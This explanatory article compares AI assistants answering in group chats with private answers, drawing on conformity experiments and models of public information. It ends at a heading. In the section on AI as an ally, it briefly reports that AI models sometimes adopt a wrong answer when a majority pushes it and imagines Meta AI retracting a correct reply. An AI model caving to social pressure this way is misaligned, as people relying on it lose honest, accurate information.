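# AI answers given to groups: persuasion, spread and caution compared with private answers

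## What changes when an AI answers a group instead of one person?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or Meta AI in WhatsApp, became popular as one-to-one tools. Companies have since added them to family group chats, public social media threads, workplace channels and meetings. In a *shared setting*, several people in a conversation see the same AI answer, while in a *private setting*, one person talks with an AI and nobody else sees the conversation. An answer in a shared setting has more readers, who can see each other's reactions, and one of them may know that the answer is wrong. Only a few researchers have used an actual AI to study how this affects people's beliefs, so much of the reasoning relies on older studies of how people influence one another.

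Suppose twelve relatives share a WhatsApp group. An aunt writes that garlic water controls blood pressure well enough to replace tablets, and her nephew replies that this is dangerous. A cousin then types "@Meta AI, can garlic water replace blood pressure tablets?" and the reply appears under the argument, where all twelve can read it. The aunt reads it knowing that her nephew is reading it too. If the cousin had asked Meta AI in a private chat, the aunt and the other relatives would have learned the answer only if the cousin shared it.

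In an early post about its AI features, WhatsApp suggested using them to try to settle a debate in a group chat, and its current product page shows someone asking @Meta AI to rule on the best musician of all time. People also ask chatbots on WhatsApp about their health. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, ran a general-purpose WhatsApp chatbot for one user at a time and sorted a sample of the typed questions by topic. Health and well-being was the largest category, at 28%. That figure mostly reflects a few heavy users, since 6% of users sent 80% of the queries, and all the questions were asked in private chats.

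### Who can call the assistant, what it can read and who sees the reply

In a WhatsApp group, any participant can call Meta AI by tagging it. WhatsApp states that only a user or a group participant can start such an exchange, and that Meta receives only what people send to the assistant. A Spanish fact-check, Maldita.es' *Es falso que la IA de Meta pueda acceder a "todos" tus* (2026), rejects a viral claim that Meta AI can read every message in a chat, and reports that it can read only the messages that mention it or that someone shares with it. In the family's group, Meta AI therefore has only the cousin's account of the dispute. If she leaves out that the aunt has already stopped taking her tablets, the answer can't take that into account, and twelve people read an answer based on one person's version of the question.

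When someone asks Meta AI a question in a group chat, the other members see both the question and the reply. End-to-end encryption, which keeps Meta from reading ordinary messages, does not cover either one, as the digital-rights group EFF explained in 2025. EFF also described a setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, that disables some Meta AI features in a given chat. It is off by default, but any member can switch it on or off unless an administrator has locked the group's settings, so one member could in principle stop Meta AI from answering the group.

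In September 2026 some users reported that tagging Meta AI had stopped working in their WhatsApp groups. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) found no confirmation from WhatsApp or Meta, and WhatsApp's Help Center still listed the feature. The article gave other possible explanations, including an outdated app, a staggered regional rollout, or another member having turned on Advanced Chat Privacy, which blocks tagging by design. A Maldita.es fact-check updated three weeks later still described tagging as the way to call the assistant. Tagging probably still works, though not for every user in every group. Meta AI also has little competition inside the app. Eltigani and colleagues note that WhatsApp moved to restrict other companies' general-purpose chatbots in January 2026, after which OpenAI and Perplexity retired theirs.

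On the social network X, a user can tag Grok, the platform's own assistant, in a reply to a post. Grok's answer, which can draw on the post and the thread around it, appears as another public reply. The audience isn't a fixed group, because anyone who opens the thread can read the answer, including people who don't know anyone involved. However, the number of people who could read it is a poor guide to how many do.

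ChatGPT's group chats sat somewhere between these two. OpenAI launched them in four countries in November 2025 and opened them to users worldwide within days. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), a user could invite up to twenty people by link, and anyone in the group could pass the link on. Unlike Meta AI, ChatGPT followed the whole conversation. OpenAI had trained it to reply only when the context called for it, though a member could always get an answer by naming it. OpenAI kept members' personal memories out of these chats and reduced sensitive content for everyone when someone under 18 took part. The choice of model depended partly on the subscription of the person ChatGPT was replying to, so the quality of the answer everyone read could vary with who had asked.

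OpenAI is retiring that product. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody can create or join a group chat from July 9, 2026. Existing chats in the UK are read-only. Elsewhere, members can keep sending messages as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on.

OpenAI's newer shared products are aimed mostly at work. Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects and personal AI*, reported at the end of September that ChatGPT was coming to the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, an organisation has to install the assistant before employees can mention @ChatGPT in a channel where it is available. It does not respond to Slack guests or work in channels shared with other companies. It runs on its own account, so it can read the conversation available to it and the tools the organisation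 has connected, but it does not get the asker's access to files or private channels. It also does not carry over anyone's saved memories. Users can approve access to personal apps for some requests, and OpenAI advises them to think first about who will see the reply.

Everyone in the conversation sees the answer. Slack's listing for the app, *ChatGPT*, presents this as an advantage because replies stay in the thread, where teammates can build on them. Some teammates may be unable to check a reply, however. OpenAI warns that they may see a link to a file ChatGPT has generated but lack permission to open it. A related product lets companies build their own agents for Slack. OpenAI lets whoever sets up an agent choose whether it replies only when mentioned or to all relevant messages, so an agent can answer without being asked.

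Shared documents are a borderline case between private and group answers. *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a workspace where people and AI edit the same pages. A colleague may later read an AI-written paragraph there without seeing the request that produced it.

In a spoken meeting, an AI assistant's answer is shared if the assistant posts it to the meeting chat or says it aloud, and private if it appears only in one participant's side panel, even with nine colleagues on the call. Nobody can reread a spoken figure unless someone has kept a recording or a transcript.

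### How a shared answer differs from a private one

WhatsApp has been testing a feature that allows something close to a controlled comparison between group and private answers. In May 2026 Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Side Chat, which gives one user private help with any WhatsApp chat and takes account of what people are discussing in it. *Whatsapp Introduces New Side Chat with Meta AI* (Mallick, 2026) describes a temporary thread that only the user who opened it can see. In June WABetaInfo, a site that tracks WhatsApp features, reported that a very small number of users had it. With Side Chat the cousin could ask her question during the quarrel and be the only one to read the reply. The comparison isn't exact, because Side Chat has the context of the argument and a tagged Meta AI does not, but it still makes it fairly easy to see what the group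 adds.

The most obvious change is that most of the audience did not ask the question. A private user wanted an answer and is likely to read it. Of the twelve relatives, one wanted the answer, two have a stake in it, and some of the other nine will scroll past it.

Group members who read the answer also know that others have read it. The aunt cannot quietly ignore the reply, because her nephew can quote it back to her. A grandmother may add a thumbs-up, or someone may write that their doctor told them the opposite, and relatives who open the chat an hour later will read the answer together with those reactions. In a private chat, only the user can object. Eltigani and colleagues found that most of their chatbot's inaccurate answers went unchallenged, which is a reason to hope that more readers would help. Whether they do is an empirical question, since each of the eleven extra readers could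 assume that somebody else has checked.

By the time the cousin tags Meta AI, two people have taken positions in front of their family, and almost any clear answer will side with one of them. A person who asks alone may also have a firm opinion, but can change it without losing face.

The last difference is that a private assistant can fit its answer to one person, which private questions often call for. In the WhatsApp study, about 22% of typed questions needed some extra context, such as one asking which multivitamin would be good "in my case". In a group of twelve relatives, the aunt may be seventy with weak kidneys and the nephew twenty-five and healthy, so a reply that suits both has to be rather general. OpenAI's decision to keep personal memory out of its shared products protects members' privacy but also makes replies more general. A member can partly make up for this by typing in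 her details, if she is willing to let the whole family read them.

These differences concern how the products work and what situation they put people in. How much they change beliefs is a separate question, and their effects don't all go in the same direction. A generic answer probably persuades less than a tailored one. Approval from several relatives might make up for that, or it might make the aunt hold her view more firmly.

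### Three meanings of amplification

The concern that groups amplify what an AI tells them could be about any of three quantities. *Persuasive weight* is how far an answer moves one person's belief or choice. *Reach* is the number of people who see the answer where it was first posted. *Onward spread* is the number of further people who encounter it because someone forwards, quotes or retells it. These can vary independently. For example, a reply in a busy public thread might have thousands of readers and persuade hardly any of them, while a private answer that nobody passes on might completely change one person's mind.

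A simple piece of accounting puts the three together:

total effect = readers × average change per reader × 1/(1 − R)

"Readers" is reach, and "average change per reader" is persuasive weight. R stands for onward spread: it is the number of new readers that each reader brings in, on average. To see where the last factor comes from, start with N readers in the group. They bring in N × R new readers, who bring in N × R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the total number of readers is

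N × (1 + R + R² + …) = N/(1 − R).

Multiplying by the average change assumes that someone who meets the answer third-hand shifts as much as someone who read the original.

This example uses invented numbers and measures belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In the private version, the cousin reads the answer alone, shifts by 20 points and tells nobody, so the total is 20. In the group version, twelve people read it and shift by 3 points each, and R is 0.1, so the total is 12 × 3 × 1/0.9 = 40. The total is twice as large, even though each reader shifts less than a sixth as much as the cousin did alone. The group answer would match the private total if each reader shifted by only 1.5 points.

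So a finding that people are harder to persuade in company would not, by itself, show that shared answers matter less. It would be equally wrong to assume that they must matter more. The private total is 20 only if the cousin keeps the answer to herself; with an R of 0.5, it would also be 40. The comparison depends, too, on what the group answer replaces. If all twelve relatives would otherwise have asked privately and shifted by 20 points each, the private total would be 240, and answering the group would greatly reduce the AI's influence.

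R needs more careful measurement as it approaches 1. An R of 0.1 adds about 11% to the total, so a rough estimate is enough. An R of 0.8 multiplies the total by five and an R of 0.9 by ten, so a small error in R can outweigh every other factor. At 1 or above, the sum has no finite value and the formula no longer applies, although a real message eventually runs out of new people to reach.

The weakest part is the assumption that everyone shifts equally. People who retell an answer tend to drop its qualifications and lend it their own backing, so later readers could shift more or less than the first ones. An average of three points per person could also mean that two relatives shifted by 18 points and ten did not move, or that six moved 10 points towards the answer and six moved 4 points away from it. The second case would leave the family more divided than before. A shift also matters more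 in some relatives than in others. The aunt is the one with the tablets, and a 20-point shift could decide whether she takes them, whereas a 3-point shift in a nephew with normal blood pressure would not change what anyone does.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for whether the answer is true. A total of 40 is good for the family if Meta AI is right about the tablets, but if it is wrong, the total measures the harm, minus any that a relative who knows better undoes.

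## Do people conform to an AI as they conform to other people?

Suppose the aunt reads Meta AI's reply and writes, "Fine, I'll keep taking the tablets." She may have changed her mind because the reply seems likely to be right, which psychologists call *informational influence*. Or she may be tired of being the only relative who defends garlic water. That would be *normative influence*, which means going along with others to avoid disapproval, often without believing them. She could write the same message in either case, but if she wrote it only to end the argument, she may well not take the tablets.

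Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how people conform to other people. Experiments that replace the group with an AI or a robot are more recent, and there are fewer of them. In the three most relevant ones, the people who dealt with an AI did so with no other participants in the conversation, so almost all the evidence on what the other eleven relatives contribute comes from the older research.

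### One person against a group

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) tested what people do when a whole group contradicts something they can plainly see. He sat small groups of male college students in a classroom and asked them to match a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in seating order. All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject heard nearly all of them before his own turn. The errors were large, between 0.75 and 1.75 inches, and students who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time. Asch had told his helpers not to look directly at the subject or act surprised, so whatever pressure the subject felt came mostly from the answers themselves.

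Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter never gave way, while a few did so nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others had not wanted to spoil the results. Many suspected that the others in the group were following the first speaker, a pattern now known as an information cascade, but agreed anyway. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done it.

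Asch then changed the number of opponents. A single opponent had little effect, with subjects wrong on 3.6% of rounds. Two opponents raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Adding more made little difference, as the rate was 35.1% with four opponents and 31.2% with fifteen.

Unanimity mattered much more. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. A dissenter who was also wrong still reduced errors. Errors fell to 9% when Asch had a helper choose a line further from the truth than the majority's, and by about a third when the helper's answer lay between the majority's and the truth.

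In another version, a partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The subject's errors jumped to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly to meet the dean.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect, at a somewhat lower level. Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 44 strict replications in a 1996 meta-analysis. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that the average error rate in those replications was 25%. They then repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five helpers and one real participant in each group, and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%.

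They also asked political questions that had no correct answer. 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when all five helpers said so, compared with 29% when all five said the opposite. The average gap across five such questions was 38 percentage points. Participants answered in front of the group, so the gap measures what they were willing to say and may overstate how far they changed their minds.

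When a question matters more, people may conform less or more, depending on how hard it is. The small payment in Bern reduced conformity, but judging the lines was fairly easy. Franzen and Mader also describe a 1996 study by Baron and colleagues, who asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, with two helpers giving wrong answers. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The samples were small, but the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right and can't work out the answer has good reason to look at what others think. The aunt is in a similar position, since her question about her tablets is both important and hard for her to check.

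### Belief and going along

Because Asch's subjects answered in front of the group, their answers can't show how many of them believed what they said. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate two kinds of influence. They defined informational influence as accepting what someone else reports "as evidence about reality", and normative influence as conforming to another's positive expectations, meaning those that feel good to meet and bad to disappoint.

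Researchers gave Asch's task to 101 students at New York University. In the face-to-face version, three helpers called out wrong answers. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who pressed buttons and saw what they took to be the others' answers as lights on a panel. Each student made 36 judgements, and the others were wrong on 24 of them. On those 24, students followed the wrong answer an average of 7.08 times (about 30%) face to face and 5.92 times (about 25%) behind the partitions.

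Hiding the students from one another removed only about a sixth of the conformity. The rest may not all have been informational, because many students had not realised that the others couldn't tell whose answer was whose. Deutsch and Gerard thought that clearer instructions would have reduced conformity further.

Another version kept the partitions and added a prize. Students learned that they were in one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Copying a wrong answer now hurt the whole group's chances, yet students did it 12.47 times on average, or 52% of the time. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the version without a prize did. Deutsch and Gerard took this as normative influence. It could also have been informational, if the prize made the others' answers look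 more careful, but the remarks about obligation support their reading. If they are right, people can feel pressure to go along even when nobody can see their faces, as long as they feel they belong to the group. Families and project teams have far more of this feeling than fifteen students in an experiment.

Students who wrote down their answers before seeing the others' followed the wrong majority less often, only 1.4 to 2.5 times out of 24, depending on the version. Writing on an erasable pad that nobody else would read also helped, though less. The aunt and her nephew had both typed their positions before the cousin tagged Meta AI, so they may be harder to persuade than relatives who have said nothing yet.

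The open textbook's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* gives the usual view in psychology that informational influence normally changes what people privately think. Normative influence serves the need to belong and can leave a person's private view unchanged. Researchers can test for this difference by asking for the answer again when the group can't see it.

People also conform more when they feel that they belong to the group. In a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, people gave an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from members of their own group, 8% of the time when it came from an opposing group, and 32% of the time when group membership played no part. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports these figures and used the study as a model for its own work. A 2019 replication by Ušto and colleagues in Bosnia and Herzegovina, included in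 *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, also found more conformity when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. Asch's students made almost no mistakes when they judged alone, so the 8% rate still suggests a small pull towards the opposing group rather than a tendency to do the opposite.

### Robots in Asch's experiment

Researchers who replaced Asch's helpers with robots have got different results. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) review three of these studies in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when the robots stated their answers but otherwise had little contact with the participants. Salomons and colleagues used a different version of the task and found that people conformed to a group of robots. Vollmer and colleagues found that children went along with the robots, while adults tended to resist.

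Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) review this research in *More Isn't Always Better* and conclude that people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to humans when the task is simple. When the answer is uncertain, as in guessing someone's emotions, robots have more informational influence. Normative influence from robots is generally weaker than from people, although a more human appearance or manner can strengthen it.

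This fits the design of Asch's task, because an adult who can see the right line doesn't need a robot's opinion and has little reason to fear its disapproval. So although the task is a good test of social pressure, it is a poor guide to what happens when people ask an AI a question they can't answer themselves.

### An AI with reasons against six people

The most direct comparison between an AI and a human majority comes from the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. In the human condition, each participant joined a video call with six helpers, who all gave the same answer aloud. In the two AI conditions, the participant heard a synthetic voice answer first. Participants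 believed the voice was an autonomous system, but a hidden researcher was playing recordings. In one condition the voice gave only its choice, and in the other it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the helpers or the AI chose an answer that went against accepted norms.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity on an index where a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. People conformed clearly less to the AI that gave no reasons than to either of the others. The difference between the six people and the AI with reasons was not statistically significant, so the paper describes the two as comparable. But with only about forty people in each condition, the margin of error is wide, and the true difference could be as large as the one between the two AI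 conditions.

Participants also entered each answer on an individual form after saying it aloud. Spoken and written answers differed 56.15% of the time in the human condition, which was a video call, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the bare AI. This is probably the best available evidence that an AI exerts little normative influence. One participant who had heard the bare AI explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

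A person who ignored the AI would give the same answer aloud and in writing, so a match between the two doesn't by itself show that the AI persuaded anyone. Participants who heard the AI answer without reasons seem mostly to have ignored it, and some told interviewers that the model must be undertrained. When the AI gave reasons, participants conformed more and their spoken and written answers matched, which suggests that it changed some people's minds. Some of these participants described the AI as a guide but still felt the decision had been their own.

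However, the AI gave arguments and the six people did not, so its influence may have come from the arguments, and a single person reading out the same two sentences might have been just as effective. The paper is also inconsistent about which way the AI pushed people. Its methods section describes the scripted answers as following moral rules against doing harm, but its discussion describes the AI as moving people towards utilitarian answers, which save the greater number. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the AI's influence may outlast the conversation, but they collected the forms during the same session, so they did not measure this.

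### Several AIs and one dissenter

Tsuchiya and Baba studied what happens when the majority consists of AIs. They asked 348 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each about one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants first recorded their own prediction, then saw advice with a short explanation from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants alone were right about 64% of the time, so the questions were much harder than Asch's.

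The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the AI, or with most of the AIs, switched to its answer.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

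Averaged over all the questions, panels of three and five AIs did not differ significantly from a single AI in how often people switched. Agreement among the AIs did matter for some questions. One dissenter among five significantly reduced switching on reoffending and dating, but not on income.

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. Suppose that each AI is right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The odds that one AI is right are 7 to 3. If three AIs agree, the odds multiply:

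(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93%.

If two AIs agree and the third disagrees, one vote cancels another and the odds are back to 7 to 3. By the same count, a 4-to-1 split should be as convincing as three AIs in agreement, and a 3-to-2 split as convincing as a single AI. In all three tasks, however, participants switched less for a 4-to-1 split than for a unanimous three, and less for a 3-to-2 split than for a single AI. Visible disagreement seems to have reduced trust in the majority more than vote counting would justify. This is only suggestive, because the AIs had learned from the same data and were not independent, and the cases on which they disagreed were probably harder.

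Trust in a unanimous panel led participants to abandon correct answers when the panel was wrong. In the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs agreed on the wrong one, compared with 60% when the panel was split.

Tsuchiya and Baba see both informational and normative influence here, but their data point mainly to informational influence. In every group, participants' average rating of the pressure they felt from the AIs was below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Some individuals were exceptions, including one who wrote of feeling a need "to go along" once the AIs formed a majority. In a follow-up experiment, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no difference on average to how often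 people followed them.

By contrast, Tsuchiya and Baba report that in earlier work on social and political issues, participants did not take agreement between several AIs as a sign of reliability, and a sense of belonging seemed to drive the shifts in opinion. The two findings may be compatible. When a question has a correct answer, agreement between advisers is evidence of what that answer is, but on a question of values people may be looking for something else, such as belonging.

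### An AI that gets persuaded

Sasaki and Inaba built a conversation that looks a little more like a group chat. One AI tried to persuade the participant to eat more healthily. The experiment had four versions, each with 120 participants in Japan, for a total of 480. In one version, participants talked to the persuader alone. In the other three, a second AI, called Yuu, took part as a fellow target of persuasion and began by raising doubts. In one of these, Yuu was persuaded in the third of five exchanges. In another, Yuu was persuaded at the same point but had first had a friendly chat with the participant. In the last, Yuu also had the friendly chat but was never persuaded.

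When Yuu gave in, participants' own acceptance rose sharply in the same exchange. The claim in the paper's title that humans follow is based largely on this rise and on the comparison between a Yuu that gave in and one that held out. After the friendly chat, participants' attitudes changed 0.625 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu gave in than when Yuu held out.

Neither version in which Yuu gave in differed significantly from the persuader alone. Only the version in which Yuu held out did, with attitudes changing 0.358 points less. Part of the jump in the third exchange may have been a recovery, because participants had been less accepting than the persuader-only group while Yuu was still raising doubts. A sceptical companion therefore clearly weakened the persuasion, but it is uncertain whether an agreeing one added anything.

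When Yuu gave in, participants who had had a friendly chat with it beforehand changed their attitudes by 0.425 points more than those who had not. If five short exchanges with a chatbot can have this effect, a relative someone has known for thirty years may have a much larger one, although the experiment included no real companions.

### One voice among people

An assistant in a group chat is usually one voice rather than a majority, but one voice can be quite persuasive if it seems to know something the others don't. Asch's subjects hardly reacted to a single opponent, but they could see the answer for themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants could not, and when they disagreed with a single AI, they gave up the prediction they had just recorded between a third and a half of the time. The question about garlic water is closer to predicting who will reoffend than to comparing lines, since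 few of the twelve relatives could check Meta AI's reply.

That influence is mainly informational. Researchers have tested this with an AI, or with something participants believed was one. In Venerina and colleagues' experiment, participants' spoken and written answers almost always matched, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure. In both studies, participants had no other participants with them, and people may be more polite to an assistant that speaks in a meeting.

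The situation changes when relatives start to endorse the chatbot's answer. Suppose the grandmother adds a thumbs-up and an uncle writes, "There you have it." Together with the nephew, that makes three relatives against the aunt, and three people were enough to produce nearly the full effect in Asch's experiments. She will also see these relatives again, so disagreeing with them could have social consequences that ignoring a chatbot does not.

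The aunt may also take their approval as evidence that the reply is correct. Treating other people's visible approval or behaviour as evidence in this way is called *social proof*. If the grandmother and the uncle know nothing about blood pressure beyond what Meta AI has just told them, their approval adds no information to the reply. Three AIs reaching the same conclusion separately would be much stronger evidence. But the relatives' disapproval can put just as much social pressure on the aunt whether they have asked a doctor or only read the same few lines she has.

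None of the three AI experiments measured whether someone gives way to people who have endorsed an AI's answer. That is an inference from two separate results. Six people who agreed got participants to say things that they contradicted on a form, and an AI did not. The inference could fail because a thumbs-up under an AI's reply commits a person to rather little, whereas Asch's helpers each gave an answer of their own. The aunt might conclude that her relatives are just repeating the AI, and count them all as one opponent. Still, many of Asch's subjects suspected that the later speakers were just repeating the first, and they agreed with the group anyway.

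A small study suggests that discussing an issue with other people can change more opinions than reading about it. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), as summarised by Franzen and Mader, asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. Of those who then read written information that contradicted their opinion, 8% changed it, compared with 38% of those who discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. An AI reply that nobody comments on is rather like the written information, while one that starts a family argument is more like the discussion. But a long discussion also contains more arguments than a page of text, so we can't attribute the whole difference to social pressure.

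An AI's reply could also help someone resist a majority. Suppose everyone in the family except the nephew believes in garlic water, and Meta AI's reply supports him. In Asch's experiment, having a single supporter reduced errors by three quarters. Another of Asch's results suggests that dissent of any kind may free people to disagree. If so, even a mistaken reply could make it easier for the nephew to speak, as long as it doesn't repeat his family's mistake.

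Treating an AI as a supporter in this sense is again an inference. The dissenting AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels weakened the influence of a majority of other AIs, and the sceptical Yuu weakened that of an AI persuader, but neither experiment had an AI side with one person against a group of people. An assistant may also be an unreliable ally, since Soffer and colleagues found that AI models sometimes adopt a wrong answer when a majority supports it. If two relatives object and Meta AI then takes back its reply, the nephew would be in the position of Asch's subjects whose partner joined the majority. Those subjects then conformed about as much as people who had never had support.

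Endorsement of an AI's answer probably has different effects in a family chat and in a public thread. Most people in a family chat see one another as members of the same group, and Abrams's figures suggest that approval from such people is especially influential. In a public thread on X, the loudest approval for a reply from Grok may come from people the reader regards as opponents, in which case it could do little for the reply or even count against it. Families' behavior is also hard to predict from experiments with strangers. Franzen and Mader leave open whether friends put more pressure on one another or make it easier to disagree. Relatives who have argued with each other for years may find it easy to disagree again.

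## Does it matter that everyone knows everyone else saw the answer?

When Meta AI replies in the family's group chat, each relative learns what it says about garlic water and also that the other eleven can read it. Learning that the others can read the answer can change what people do even if they already knew what it said. Researchers call something *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. They have studied common knowledge with pamphlets, a village loudspeaker and numbers on a screen rather than with AI assistants, so applying their results to an AI is an inference.

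### Knowing that the others know

Suppose three of the aunt's siblings each think she should see a doctor, but each will say so only if the other two join in, because nobody wants to nag her alone. Each asks Meta AI privately and learns that garlic water can't replace blood pressure tablets. None of them knows that the others have learned this too, so they all stay quiet.

Even if the brother found out that both his sisters had asked, each sister would still think she was the only one who knew, so he would expect her to keep quiet. If the reply appears in the group chat, each sibling can see that the others have it and that they know he or she has it too. This makes speaking up much safer, even though nobody has learned anything new about garlic.

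Michael Chwe argued in his book *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies work partly because the people in a crowd can see one another taking in the same message. He found a similar pattern in advertising. Morris and Shin summarise his evidence in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach a large audience, and the products they advertise at that price tend to have a prominent social side.

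### How much more weight a public answer gets

The economists Morris and Shin worked out how much extra influence a public message should have on people who want to match one another. They had financial markets and central banks in mind, but their model also fits an office. Suppose everyone in a large team has to estimate how many weeks a project will take. An AI assistant posts an estimate of 12 weeks in the team's channel, while one engineer's experience suggests 6 weeks. She wants both to be right and to be close to her colleagues' figures, because they will all plan around one another's estimates.

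In the model, everyone sees the same public signal, y, and each person also has a private signal, x. Both equal the true value plus a random error, and all the errors are independent. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Public precision is α and private precision is β. The engineer's best estimate of the truth weights each signal by its precision:

belief = (αy + βx)/(α + β).

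If the two signals are equally precise, she believes the project will take 9 weeks.

Her answer also depends on r, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she cares about matching the others. Her best choice is

action = (1 − r) × (her estimate of the truth) + r × (the average action she expects from the others).

She can't see her colleagues' private signals, but she knows they have all seen the 12. Since her best estimate is 9, she expects their private signals to average 9 and their beliefs to average 10.5, halfway between 9 and 12. Her colleagues are also guessing what everyone else believes, and she expects those guesses to average 11.25. Each further round of guessing about guesses moves closer to 12.

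To find where this settles, suppose that everyone puts a weight k on their private signal and 1 − k on the public one. The engineer then expects the average action to be k times her estimate of the truth plus (1 − k)y. Putting this into the rule for her action gives the weight on her own private signal:

k = (1 − r + rk) × β/(α + β).

Solving for k gives k = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)). The weight on the public signal is α/(α + β(1 − r)), compared with α/(α + β) in her belief. With α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, the weight is 0.67 instead of 0.50, and she tells the team 10 weeks. With r = 0.9, the weight is 0.91 and she says about 11.5 weeks.

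In both cases she still believes that the answer is 9, so the public setting changes only what she does. Someone who judged the AI's influence by her answer to the team would think the AI had moved her belief by four weeks, when the actual change was three.

The extra weight also depends on the question. Whether the aunt's tablets work doesn't depend on what her relatives take, so r should be close to zero when she decides whether to swallow one. Under the model, a group answer then has about as much influence as a private one. But r may be much higher when she decides what to write in the chat.

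People may want to match others for practical reasons, as the engineer does, or because of normative influence. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) apply the model to social norms, where people give public information extra weight because it helps them conform. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find the same effect in a broad class of economic situations in which people gain from acting alike. Morris and Shin show that when people would rather differ from one another, the effect reverses and they rely more on their private information. A team trying to come up with ten different ideas might therefore give a shared AI answer less weight than its accuracy warrants.

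### When the extra weight does harm

Errors in people's private information tend to cancel out across a group, but an error in a public signal pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin showed that people who want to match one another can rely on a public signal so heavily that making it more precise leaves them further from the truth on average. This happens in their model even though everyone is rational, because each person correctly expects the others to rely on the signal.

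The damage depends on how good the public signal is. The table shows the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth, calculated from their formula with r = 0.75 and a private precision of 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the public signal | People also want to match | People act on their own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
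| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A very imprecise public signal makes the group worse off than having no public signal. A public signal as precise as each person's own information helps, but less than it would if people simply acted on what they believed.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports openness by central banks, though many readers had taken the original paper as an argument against it. More public precision does harm only when α/β, the ratio of public to private precision, is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is positive only when r is above one half, and it peaks at 1/8 when r = 0.75. The public signal would therefore have to be less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information, which means its typical error would be more than 2.8 times as large. Svensson also showed that a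 public signal at least as precise as each person's own information is always better than none.

In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but pointed out two limits. First, a public signal is better than none only if its precision exceeds β(2r − 1). This threshold is high when people care about little except matching, and at r = 0.95 it is 90% of private precision. Second, the original model assumes that public and private errors are independent. In their example with correlated errors, a central bank can do harm by using an extra source that makes its announcement more precise, because the source shares an error with what people already think.

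Their second point is probably more important for AI. A chatbot is likely to be more accurate about garlic and blood pressure than most of the twelve relatives, so Svensson's condition for harm would rarely hold. But the chatbot may have learned from the same health websites that misled the aunt, and then its errors and hers would not be independent.

The result also depends on what counts as a good outcome. In Morris and Shin's model, matching is a zero-sum contest, so the group gains nothing from agreeing. Michael Woodford changed this assumption in 2005 and found that more precise public information always helps when coordination is valuable in itself. His version often fits a project team better, since ten people who all plan for the same slightly wrong date may do better than ten who plan for different dates. By contrast, James and Lawler (2007) found that a central bank that can also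 act directly on the economy should never disclose its information. Their argument is less relevant to an assistant that can only answer questions.

### Testing the model with paid volunteers

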